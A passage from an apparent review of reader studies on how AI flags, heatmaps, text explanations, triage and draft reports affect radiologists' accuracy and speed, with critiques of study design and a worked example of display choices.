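| Followed an altered suggestion shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed their rating to follow an altered suggestion shown afterwards | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The researchers call the first error automation bias and the second anchoring-related bias, although a reader who makes the second error gives up a first judgement instead of clinging to it. The two least experienced radiologists benefited most from the heatmaps. Of the altered suggestions shown first, they followed 41.7% without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. The two most experienced followed 30.0% without heatmaps and still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases with them.

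The benefit may be smaller than the table suggests. When an altered suggestion was shown first, heatmaps multiplied the odds of following it by 0.56 in the researchers' adjusted analysis, compared with 0.38 in the raw counts. An odds ratio of 0.56 would lower the rate from 36.1% to about 24%, a reduction of a third rather than a half.

The order of the sessions is a more serious problem. Every radiologist saw the heatmaps last, on a third reading of the same mammograms. By then they had used an AI whose suggestions were wrong in at least 30% of cases. Like Meyer's students, they may have adjusted to how reliable the advice was and become more sceptical between the second and third sessions. The experiment cannot separate that change from the effect of the heatmaps.

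Another doubt is that readers may spot the altered suggestions more easily than a network's own errors. Suppose the network rates a mammogram with a small cancer as category 4, which normally leads to a biopsy, and the researchers display category 3, which normally leads to a follow-up examination some months later. If they computed the heatmap from the network's original score, it would still mark the cancer. The reader would see a strongly coloured mass beside a fairly reassuring category, and the mismatch would expose the alteration. When a network underrates a cancer, there is no such mismatch, because the category and the heatmap come from the same calculation. The heatmap may then colour the mass only faintly or mark some other part of the breast.

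AuntMinnieEurope does not report which scores the researchers used for the heatmaps. If the network scored each category separately, the researchers could have computed a heatmap for the altered category, which would weaken this objection. Otherwise, the readers may have learned to spot a conflict that a real error would not produce.

The experiment probably also contained a better test of whether heatmaps help readers catch the network's real mistakes. The researchers left 140 suggestions unaltered, and unless the network was perfect, some of these were wrong. The test would compare how often readers followed those errors with and without heatmaps. The published accuracy for the unaltered cases, 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, pools correct and wrong suggestions. The difference also combines the effect of the suggestions with that of the heatmaps.

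Pesapane and his co-workers describe the experiment as a controlled demonstration, not an estimate of how often such errors happen in screening. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a product in use would be.

### Boxes on chest radiographs

A box around the suspicious area also seemed to reduce errors in an earlier experiment. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues told six radiologists that they were evaluating several AI programs. There was no program, and a thoracic radiologist had chosen every result. The readers used radiographs to decide whether each of 90 patients, half of whom had lung cancer, needed a follow-up CT scan. The supposed AI result, "normal" or "abnormal", appeared in the corner of each radiograph, and the experimenter read it aloud. The result was wrong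 for twelve patients, four with cancer who were labelled "normal" and eight without cancer who were labelled "abnormal".

The radiologists read the same images in four sessions, three of them with AI. In two of those three, they believed that the hospital would keep the AI's result in the patient's file, and in the other they believed that it would delete the result. The table shows the error rates of five radiologists on the 12 cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers excluded the sixth radiologist, who had not fully believed the cover story.

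| Session | Cancers without a recommended CT | Patients without cancer for whom readers recommended CT |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, box on "abnormal" images | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The box lowered the share of missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04). But the box appeared only when the AI's result was "abnormal", and on these four cancers the result was "normal". The readers therefore missed fewer cancers on images that had no box, so the improvement did not come from inspecting an explanation and finding it wrong.

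Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved readers effort on other images, leaving them more attention for the supposedly normal ones. Practice is another possible cause, because the session with boxes always came last and was each radiologist's fourth reading of the same images. The fall from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to only two or three readings, since four cancers and five readers make 20 readings per session.

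The eight false positives are a more direct test of the claim, because the readers could look inside the box and see whether it contained a lesion. They recommended CT for 51.4% of these patients before seeing any AI result, 86.0% after seeing the result without the box, and 80.5% after seeing it with the box. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance (p = 0.19). Most of the harmful increase in CT recommendations therefore remained even when the readers knew exactly where to look.

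Telling the radiologists that the hospital would delete the AI's result lowered the false positives as much as the box did, from 86.0% to 80.5% (p = 0.03). The researchers infer that radiologists are less willing to disagree with AI when the disagreement is recorded. Some of Kim and colleagues' readers gave a similar reason for recommending follow-up of aneurysm flags they doubted. An explanation cannot help in such cases, because the reader already doubts the flag and follows it for another reason.

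Readers did recommend CT for more of the cancers that the AI had correctly called "abnormal" when the result came with a box (p < 0.001). AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that in a German experiment, internal and emergency medicine physicians read chest radiographs more accurately when correct AI advice came with annotations on the image, while radiologists improved only slightly. Helping doctors find a real lesion is a different task from getting them to reject a false positive.

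### Explanations that came with the AI's own errors

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, avoided the main weaknesses of both experiments. They used a real network's errors, took the explanations from that network and randomised the order of the conditions. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest radiographs but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 radiographs, giving about 6,800 judgements in total.

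For each radiograph, the participants saw some information about the patient and one finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia. They rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. Twenty of the suggestions came without an explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a short text and 20 with both. The model had learned to write the texts by training on sentences in hospital reports that link a finding to its visible signs. The participants believed they were working with four AI models, but the same network made all the suggestions. Of the suggestions, 70% were correct.

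Three experienced radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. This rating is separate from whether the AI's suggestion was correct, because an explanation can accurately describe a hazy area at the base of the right lung and still name the wrong disease. The table gives one published example of each combination.

| | Explanation rated in the better half | Explanation rated in the worse half |
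|---|---|---|
| AI correct | Pneumonia: participants usually accepted the correct suggestion | Aspiration (inhaled food or fluid): participants did worse than without an explanation |
| AI wrong | Alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air spaces): participants accepted the error more often | Atelectasis: the poor explanation helped participants notice the error |

Averaged over all radiographs, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated correct suggestions from wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with only the text than with the heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They were about 10 points more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with a text from the better half of the explanations than when it had no explanation.

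The text had the opposite effect when the AI was correct but its explanation was poor, and participants were 6.6 points more accurate with the text than with the heatmap. These results are consistent with the text simply making people agree with the AI more often, which raises accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong. Participants agreed with 67.3% of the suggestions that came with text alone and with an average of 63.8% of the others.

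Participants made better use of an explanation's quality when they had both the heatmap and the text. When a good explanation accompanied a correct suggestion, or a poor one accompanied a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 6.3 points higher with the heatmap and text together than with no explanation. When quality and correctness did not match, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with the heatmap alone than with no explanation, and about 3.9 points lower with both, although the second difference could be due to chance.

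A reader can't tell whether a good-looking explanation belongs to a correct suggestion, so the benefit of explanations depends on how closely their quality tracks correctness in a particular tool. In this experiment, wrong suggestions generally had worse explanations, which participants could use as a cue. The researchers also chose cases so that explanations of every quality were well represented, and a commercial tool may have a different mix. Zain and colleagues found that maps for wrong labels tend to highlight real abnormalities, which suggests that wrong suggestions with good-looking explanations are common in some networks.

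### Other comparisons of formats

In a British-led experiment, a heatmap made some readers less accurate even before they knew the AI's diagnosis. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recruited 40 radiographers, the professionals who take the images, and 54 radiography students for *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. Each participant received three X-ray examinations of the arm, wrist or hand, chosen at random from a set of 21. They judged each image first without AI feedback, then with a heatmap, and finally learned whether the AI had found an abnormality and how confident it was. The AI was correct on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

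| Participants' accuracy | Before AI | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct, everyone | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong, everyone | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| AI wrong, radiographers | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

The heatmap did not improve participants' accuracy, whether the AI was correct or wrong. The falls in the last three rows could be due to chance. Accuracy fell more clearly on examinations that showed an abnormality, from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap, and then rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis.

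The display order may explain that drop. Participants who did not yet know the AI's result could not tell whether a bright area on the wrist supported "abnormal" or "normal". Most of the improvement after the AI's diagnosis appeared came from the diagnosis itself. The confidence figure was not a reliable safeguard either, since the AI was 99.3% confident in one of its wrong diagnoses.

This experiment provides little evidence about clinical accuracy, because about 43% of the participants used a mobile phone, and they were right only about half the time without AI. The figures after the diagnosis count whole examinations, while the earlier ones count individual images, so the comparison before and after the heatmap is more reliable.

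Wagner and Schlippe tested more formats with fewer cases. Their 33 participants, only 12% of whom specialised in radiology, saw the AI's diagnosis alone and with eight kinds of explanation, including a heatmap, a box, a report, a chatbot conversation and combinations of these. For each format, participants considered one correct and one wrong AI diagnosis. Across all formats, 50% trusted the wrong diagnoses, and participants made the most false diagnoses with the heatmap.

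The study tested each format with only one wrong AI diagnosis, so an unusually hard case could make a format look worse than it is. The heatmap's poor result is therefore weaker evidence than Kayser and colleagues' finding that participants resisted wrong suggestions better with heatmaps than with text. Participants in the study with one wrong diagnosis per format also rated the heatmap lowest for understandability, at 2.73 out of 5. They rated a box combined with a report highest, at 4.18, but 32% of their diagnoses with that format were false and another 20% were partly false.

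An explanation can expose an error even to someone who can't read the images. In one of Wagner and Schlippe's examples, the AI's diagnosis is atelectasis, but the report underneath describes a small pneumothorax and otherwise clear lungs. Anyone who reads both will notice that they disagree. A more consistent model would not produce this kind of contradiction, so its errors would be harder to detect.

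### Trust and usefulness ratings

Readers' opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for these tests. Kayser and colleagues' participants rated text above heatmaps on all five qualities in the questionnaire. They also thought the model was 17% less accurate when it gave heatmaps than when it gave text, although the network was the same. But when the AI was wrong, the text led them to make more mistakes.

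Readers can also lose trust in an AI and still be misled by it. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, students' average trust in the AI fell from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5, and radiographers' fell from 3.9 to 3.2. This was sensible, since the AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations. But the students' accuracy on those nine fell by almost ten percentage points after they had seen all the AI's output.

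The evidence for written reasoning consists mainly of readers' own ratings. Two radiologists tried Myronenko and colleagues' model on ten cases. They read each case first with a plain list of findings and then with the model's full reasoning, and answered a questionnaire after each reading. They felt more confident with the reasoning and agreed more strongly that the AI had not biased them towards incorrect conclusions. They also said they would re-examine the image if the AI disagreed with them.

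A reader who had accepted a convincing error would not know it, and so would also report that the AI caused no bias. The researchers added no deliberate errors and did not compare the final reports with an independent diagnosis. The radiologists' comments do describe some benefits. One radiologist noticed a displaced windpipe only after reading the AI's reasoning, and in another case the reasoning supported a more specific diagnosis that later proved correct. Because the AI was right in both cases, they do not show that the radiologists would have noticed a wrong observation.

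Sánchez is concerned that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the underlying output deserves, and says the studies identified in the review did not test this. Kayser and colleagues' results support the concern, but their model wrote brief texts in the style of hospital reports. A page or two of first-person reasoning might have a stronger effect, or it might give readers more chances to find a contradiction.

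### When an explanation can expose an error

The mixed results make more sense if an explanation helps readers reject wrong flags only when it looks different for correct and wrong flags and checking it takes less effort than examining the image for that finding without it.

A likelihood ratio can express the first condition. If a reader judges each explanation as plausible or implausible, the ratio for a plausible explanation is the share of correct flags with plausible explanations divided by the share of false flags with plausible explanations. If the two shares are equal, the explanation gives the reader no new information. In the worked example with ten findings, 36% of flags were correct. We can compare two hypothetical kinds of heatmap for those flags.

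| | Informative heatmap | Uninformative heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags with a plausible map | 90% | 84% |
| False flags with a plausible map | 40% | 80% |
| Probability that the flag is correct if the map is plausible | 56% | 37% |
| Probability that the flag is correct if the map is implausible | 8% | 31% |

A radiologist can use the informative heatmap to dismiss many false flags, though one in ten correct flags will also look wrong. The uninformative heatmap leaves the probability close to 36% whether or not the map looks plausible. It can still do harm, because most of its maps look plausible, and a reader who takes a plausible map as confirmation will accept many false flags. Better localisation in the maps for false flags can make this worse, because a network that learned always to colour the correct organ would make its false flags more convincing.

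The second condition is about the reader's time. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, participants took an average of 36.0 seconds per radiograph without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. The explanations added time because participants still had to look at the radiograph. If radiologists took the same extra time for each of the 755 flags in the worked example, heatmaps would add about 45 minutes per 1,000 radiographs and text about 86 minutes. Radiologists may be faster than these participants, so these estimates are rough.

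The extra minutes are worthwhile if they prevent enough errors. But if checking an explanation takes as long as examining the image for the finding, a busy reader has little reason to do both. Skipping the explanation wastes only the resources used to display it, but a reader who skips the examination and trusts the explanation because it sounds reasonable may accept an error that looking at the image would have revealed.

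An explanation can meet the second condition without meeting the first. A box can speed up the reader's own examination by limiting it to a small area, even though it gives no reason for the flag. Whether the reader then rejects a false flag depends on what the image shows there and on the reader's skill.

### A nodule, an enlarged heart and a three-part report

A radiologist can check a small box on a suspected nodule quickly, whereas checking without the box means searching both lungs. The radiologist looks inside the box and decides whether the rounded shadow is a nodule, a vessel seen end-on or the place where two ribs cross. The box looks the same in each case, so the accuracy of the check depends on whether the reader can tell these shadows apart. If the shadow is faint, the reader may still accept a false box or, as the doctors in Toda and colleagues' study often did, reject a correct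 one.

An earlier scan showing the same vessel loop would have been more useful to the residents who were misled by false aneurysm flags, because it would have added evidence they did not already have. A better-placed or more detailed box would not have helped them.

A heatmap for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) does not meet the first condition. Because the network judges the heart's size, the heatmap will usually highlight the heart whether the flag is correct or false. The radiologist already knows where the heart is and has to decide whether it is too large.

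A measurement is a better way to check whether the heart is enlarged. Radiologists commonly divide the greatest width of the heart by the greatest inner width of the chest and consider a ratio above 0.5 enlarged on a standard back-to-front image of an adult. If the software draws both lines and displays widths of 14.4 cm and 30 cm, the ratio is 0.48, and the reader can reject the flag after checking that the ends of the lines are in the right places. A heart 16.5 cm wide in the same chest would give a ratio of 0.55, which would confirm the flag.

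The ratio can still mislead on a portable front-to-back image, where the heart looks larger because it is farther from the detector. A flag on such an image may be false even if both lines are placed correctly. The display would need to indicate how the technologist took the image, which a heatmap cannot do.

A fluent report on several findings is the hardest of the three to check. The invented 72-year-old man has consolidation in his right lung and a nodule in his left but no effusion. An AI draft might read: "There is consolidation at the right base. A small nodule is present in the left upper zone. The angle beside the left diaphragm is rounded, in keeping with a small pleural effusion." The first two sentences are correct. The third describes the angle accurately but wrongly attributes its shape to an effusion, when an old illness rounded it.

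This third sentence is the kind of explanation that misled Kayser and colleagues' participants. A radiologist who checks it against the image finds the rounded angle exactly where it is described. The two correct sentences before it may make it more believable, although they are weak evidence about the effusion.

The reader therefore has to check each finding separately. If each of three statements is correct 90% of the time and the errors are independent, about 27% of such reports contain at least one false statement. Judging whether the paragraph as a whole sounds right does not identify which statement is false. To reject the effusion, the radiologist needs an earlier radiograph on which the angle was already rounded, or a side view that shows no fluid. A warning that the software had not compared the image with earlier ones would be more useful than another sentence describing the angle.

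None of the reader experiments described here tested whether a correct explanation for one finding makes readers more likely to accept a false one beside it. The Milan readers received one category for each mammogram, Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists looked for one lesion, and Kayser and colleagues' participants judged one suggested finding per radiograph. To test this effect, researchers could keep the false effusion sentence the same and vary whether the sentences about the consolidation and the nodule are correct.

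## Choosing when and how AI output appears during the read

A department also has to decide when the radiologist sees the AI's output. Each of the four placements introduced earlier invites different errors.

| Placement | What the radiologist does | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Opens images in the order the software sets | An urgent finding that the software missed waits longer |
| Flags from the start | Searches the image with the flags in view | Accepting false flags and searching unflagged areas less |
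| Flags after a first read | Records an opinion, then looks at the flags and revises it if necessary | Defending the first opinion against a correct flag |
| Draft report | Checks, edits and signs text that the software has written | Signing a wrong sentence or overlooking an omission |

Hospitals can combine these approaches. The Singapore hospital used triage and drafting together, and the Swedish MASAI trial combined risk scores with marks that appeared after radiologists had looked at the images unaided.

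### Triage

Triage adds no reading time, because the radiologist reads the same images in a different order. Suppose 100 chest radiographs are waiting, each takes two minutes to report, and one shows a pneumothorax. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, the patient with the pneumothorax waits 99 minutes on average. Suppose instead that software moves the radiographs it flags to the front, and that it detects 85% of pneumothoraces and wrongly flags 22 of the other 99 radiographs, roughly as vendor B's tool would have done in the Ankara study. The average wait falls to 22 minutes if the software detects the pneumothorax and rises to 121 minutes if it does not. The overall average is 37 minutes, even though nearly all the flags are false.

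An AI tool that produces too many false positives for its marks to be useful on the image can still be useful for sorting the reading queue. This works best if radiologists do not treat an image's place in the queue as evidence of disease.

The software in the Singapore study classed pneumothorax and pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen) as critical. It classed consolidation, effusion, nodules, an enlarged heart and a widened central chest as urgent, and atelectasis, calcification and fibrosis as not urgent. Sridharan and colleagues measured the time from the start of a reporting session to each finished report. With AI, the median was 19 minutes for critical radiographs and 64 minutes for normal ones. Without AI, the medians were 563 and 672 minutes, and times did not differ significantly between urgency levels.

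The difference between 19 and 64 minutes shows the effect of sorting, though only 28 radiographs were critical. Sorting cannot explain why normal radiographs were also finished about ten hours sooner, because moving some images forward moves others back. The software also helped write the reports. The measured times depend on the length of the session, so they do not show how long patients waited.

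Triage can also affect how many people read an image. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. The researchers in that study propose that AI read every examination first and send only the high-risk ones to a radiologist. On stored images, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. If the software wrongly rated an image low-risk, no radiologist would read it, whereas in a sorted queue one eventually would.

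### Flags in view from the start

The largest experiment with this placement found no average benefit. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest radiographs with and without AI, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI showed a probability for each finding but no heatmap, box or reason. The probabilities were on the screen from the start for 192 of the radiologists. The other 35 read 50 images without AI and then again with it.

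The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participants, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. An ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have reached 0.88. In practice, radiologists were no more accurate on average with the AI's probabilities than without them, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

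Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, so they had not ignored it. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range, and these gains and losses cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a version of the earlier odds calculation, in which the AI's likelihood ratio and the reader's own odds each carry a weight:

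log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(reader's own odds).

A radiologist who combined independent evidence correctly would give the AI's output (b) and their own opinion (d) a weight of 1 each. In the model that best fitted the data, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far less weight than their own opinion. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% chance of being present, and the tool in the worked example flags it with a likelihood ratio of 18. If the two judgements are independent, the probability should rise to 82%. With the fitted weights, it rises only to 38%.

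Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect". They define automation bias as giving the AI more weight than one's own information, which is a narrower definition than following the AI's wrong advice. A radiologist can therefore show automation neglect on average and still accept some false flags.

The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same image. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, while the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, it looks like further evidence for the finding, and with the fitted weights the radiologist's estimate rises to about 50%. But the AI has assessed the same shadow and found it less suspicious than the radiologist did, so it may be better to lower the estimate. In the experiment, radiologists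 tended to raise their estimates when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, where correct updating would have lowered them.

The researchers calculate from these results that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Far more cases would go to radiologists with AI if radiologists could learn to combine the AI's opinion with their own correctly. The calculation relies on a research model and uses expert agreement as its standard, so it is a weak basis for letting software report images unsupervised.

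### Which radiologists gained

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined which of 140 radiologists from the same project benefited from AI, in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the experts', on a scale from 0 to 100. Across 15 findings, AI reduced error by 1.4 points for the radiologist it helped most and increased it by 1.3 points for the radiologist it harmed most. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

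Experience did not clearly predict which radiologists would gain. In Yu and colleagues' supplementary tables, error fell by 0.20 points among radiologists with up to six years of experience and did not change among those with more, but this difference could be due to chance. Specialising in chest radiology or having used AI before made no clear difference either.

Weaker radiologists did not reliably benefit more from AI, although a simpler analysis would have suggested that they did. A radiologist who does badly on a set of images partly through bad luck will probably do better on the same images next time, with or without AI. Measuring skill and benefit on the same images made each extra point of unaided error appear to add 0.36 points of benefit. With separate images, the figure was 0.08, which was not clearly different from zero. A department that compares its weakest readers before and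 after installing a tool could likewise credit the tool for improvement that was due to chance.

The accuracy of the AI's output mattered more. When its probability was within 20 points of the experts', radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points away, their error rose by 17 points, although AI errors that large were rare. This may help explain why experience predicted so little, since experienced radiologists can also be misled by a probability with no location to check. The result is consistent with the aneurysm experiment, in which false flags mainly affected residents, because the participants here were practising radiologists.

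AI probabilities that were too high did more harm than those that were too low by the same amount. One reason may be that the radiologists already overestimated disease. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the radiologists put the average probability of the two main findings at 23%, while the experts considered about 15% of cases positive. Low AI probabilities would have corrected some of that excess. For the Nottingham readers, whose test set consisted mostly of cancers, the software's misses did more harm.

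Two commentators quoted in Health Imaging's *'Too many cooks in the kitchen'* suggest that more transparent AI could raise trust and make its effects more consistent. The project did not test this, and Kayser and colleagues found that a text explanation can also make wrong advice more persuasive.

Other researchers have reported large time savings. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists took a median of 3,279 seconds to read 50 radiographs without AI and 1,926 seconds to read another 50 with it, and their average score rose from 597 to 619. But everyone read the unaided set first and the two sets contained different images, so practice or easier cases could explain part of both changes. Agarwal and colleagues randomised the order for most of their participants, so the small increase in reading time they found is better evidence of how a display that shows only probabilities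 affects speed.

### Flags after an unaided look

If radiologists record what they see before the AI flags appear, the flags cannot influence that search. The radiologists can then check whether a flag adds something new. This order takes the most time because they complete an ordinary read and then consider the flags.

Reading first without AI also gives the reader an opinion to defend. In Toda and colleagues' study, doctors who read this way rejected a third of the AI's correct marks on lesions they had missed. A first opinion doesn't reliably protect against wrong advice either. In the Milan experiment, readers followed altered suggestions almost as often when they had already given a rating as when they saw the suggestion first.

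The main randomised evidence comes from the MASAI screening trial of women aged 40 to 74. In the control group, the two radiologists reading each examination could see each other's assessments. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Conti and colleagues explain that one radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, looking first without the software's marks and then with them.

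In the first results, published in 2023, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI (244 cancers) and 5.1 without it (203 cancers). Recalls, false positives and consensus meetings did not increase, and reading work fell by 44%. Of the 41 additional cancers, 22 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never cause illness, so finding more of them can lead to unnecessary treatment. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the detection rate in the full trial was 29% higher with AI.

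The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), tested whether AI-supported screening led to more interval cancers. The rates given earlier correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The result met the trial's test for being no worse than standard reading. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents the difference as a reduction, but a confidence interval calculated from these approximate counts runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. AusDoc also reports 21% fewer large interval tumours and 27% fewer of the non-luminal A subtypes, which tend to grow faster, but these figures come from even smaller counts.

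Sensitivity was also higher with AI (p = 0.031, according to the medical reference service epocrates). The published sensitivities and interval-cancer rates imply that screening with AI found about 75 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer women developed an interval cancer. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening round. Finding them early may still help, but the trial has not yet shown whether it saves lives. Gommers and colleagues list the Swedish government, the Swedish Cancer Society and a confederation of regional cancer centres as funders.

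The AI group in MASAI received both the risk scores and the marks, so the trial cannot show what the marks contributed, and its success is not evidence for any particular form of explanation. No woman in that group had more than the two standard readings, so additional readers cannot explain the higher detection rate. The scores may have made radiologists look harder at high-risk mammograms, or the marks may have shown them cancers they had overlooked. Separating these effects would require a trial with one group given only scores and another given only marks. A further comparison would be needed to test whether looking without marks first made any difference.

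In ordinary practice, a radiologist who knows that AI marks will follow may only glance at the image first, and this will go undetected unless the software prompts for an opinion before showing the marks. But keeping both that first opinion and the AI's output on file may make some radiologists less willing to overrule the AI, as Bernstein and colleagues' experiment suggested.

### Draft reports

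Having the AI draft the report saves the most time. In the Singapore study, eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest radiographs, first without AI and then, at least four weeks later, with the software's structured draft. The table shows the median time from opening an image to finishing the report.

| Findings on the radiograph | Without AI | With AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 min | 14 s |
| One | 2 min | 45 s |
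| Two | 2 min | 62 s |
| Three or more | 2 min | 68 s |

The tool saves less time when there is more to check. The measured saving may also be imprecise, since every unaided median in the table is exactly two minutes. This is possibly because the archive recorded times only to the minute. The radiologists had seen the images before, and they had to use the drafting tool in the second session. Singapore's health ministry and a government digital office paid for the software's deployment, and the researchers report no financial support for the study itself.

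For radiographs that the software classed as normal, the median time with AI was 12 seconds. A radiologist can recognise a clearly normal chest quickly, and much of the usual two minutes may go on dictation. But 12 seconds leaves little time to search for a rib fracture or a misplaced catheter, which the software is not designed to detect. Radiologists rarely added a finding to the drafts. This could mean that the drafts left out very little or that radiologists did not notice the omissions.

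The researchers could check this in their own data, because each radiologist had also reported the same radiographs without AI. Comparing the two reports would show which findings the radiologist left out when the draft omitted them. CT or an independent panel could then determine which report was correct. Sridharan and colleagues did not assess accuracy or discrepancies between reports, so their study supports a claim about speed but not about safety.

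A later report suggests that drafts also reduce errors, but it is hard to evaluate. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes an evaluation of Aidoc's First Read software on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest radiographs. When radiologists used the drafts, clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% for CT and 31% for radiographs. The December 2026 post names no published paper, funder or reference standard and does not explain how the researchers chose the comparison reports. It also omits the original error rate, so the absolute benefit is unclear. For example, if 30 of every 1,000 radiograph reports had contained such a discrepancy, a 31% reduction would leave about 21. Hospitals should treat these figures as unverified until the full study is available.

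### Arranging several flags on one screen

The display also has to order the flags, whenever they appear, but evidence on how to do this is scarce. The Singapore study ordered images by urgency, not the flags within an image, and used the tool's existing thresholds. The following rules therefore rest mostly on reasoning from the experiments.

One way to order AI findings is to multiply the probability that each is present by the harm of missing it. This is a compromise between sorting by score, which would put an obvious calcification above a possible pneumothorax, and sorting by urgency alone, which can put a usually false flag at the top of every list. To illustrate with invented harm ratios, suppose missing a pneumothorax is 49 times as harmful as a false flag, and missing a consolidation is 5 times as harmful. A pneumothorax with a probability of 4% then gets about 2, while a consolidation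 with a probability of 70% gets 3.5 and comes first. A department might still put pneumothorax first because checking for it takes only seconds.

**Tools should hide low scores but report reliable negatives.** Fewer flags leave the radiologist less to check, and the Nottingham readers took longer over mammograms with many marks. But Agarwal and colleagues found that AI helped most when it gave a finding a very low probability, and a screen that shows only positive flags leaves those results out. A short line such as "pneumothorax unlikely" would include them. It should appear only for findings that the tool rarely misses, because radiologists may stop looking for anything marked as unlikely.

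If overlapping labels such as "lung opacity" and "consolidation" appear as separate flags, a radiologist can mistake one piece of evidence for two. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, so they might also treat overlapping flags as independent of each other. The display could group these flags by showing "opacity at the right base" once, with consolidation and atelectasis listed beneath it as possible causes. An effusion and the collapsed lung beside it should also appear together, but they are different findings, so the radiologist should be able to accept one and reject the other.

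**Showing uncertainty.** At the December 2026 conference of the Radiological Society of North America, Manisha Bahl presented a mammography system that sorts its output into three zones: reliable positive results, reliable negative results, and cases it flags for radiologists to decide using their own judgement. The table gives the figures from the body of *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), whose summary gives a sensitivity of 93% instead of 95%.

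| | Without AI | Standard AI | AI with three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Specificity, positive predictive value and the area under the ROC curve did not differ significantly. The system may have helped readers recognise cancers, or it may have made them more willing to call a case suspicious, with a loss of specificity too small for the study to detect. About a third of the mammograms that unaided readers called negative showed cancer, so the test set must have contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. This conference result is promising, but the article does not give the number of readers or cases, and Bahl said that larger reader studies are necessary.

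**Withholding uncertain output.** Agarwal and colleagues' results offer some support for a rule of hiding output when the AI is unsure, because middling probabilities made radiologists less accurate. But they did not test a display that hid only those probabilities, and a radiologist who knows the rule could infer that a missing result means "possible". The software should replace an unreliable result with a message such as "no reliable result for effusion", because a radiologist might take a blank to mean that the finding is absent.

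It should also apply the rule separately to each finding. If the patient is rotated, the heart's size may be impossible to judge even though a large effusion is still visible, and a single "uncertain" label for the whole image would hide the useful result about the effusion.

### One radiograph with five flags

The invented 72-year-old man can show how the placement of AI output changes the report. Suppose he also has a calcified aorta and a broken rib, and a skin fold crosses his right lung on the image. The software correctly flags the consolidation, the nodule and the calcification. It also flags a pleural effusion, because of the rounded angle beside his diaphragm, and a pneumothorax, because of the skin fold. It misses the broken rib because it cannot detect rib fractures.

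The table shows how the radiograph might be read under two designs. The outcomes are invented, but the experiments make each kind of error or correction plausible.

| Finding | Present? | AI drafts the report | AI appears after a recorded first read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | Yes | Kept in the draft | Reported at the first read |
| Nodule | Yes | Kept in the draft | Missed at first, added after the flag |
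| Calcified aorta | Yes | Kept in the draft | Reported at the first read |
| Pleural effusion | No | **Kept in the draft** | Dismissed at the first read and again after the flag |
| Pneumothorax | No | Deleted | Rejected after the flag |
| Rib fracture | Yes | **Overlooked** | Reported at the first read |

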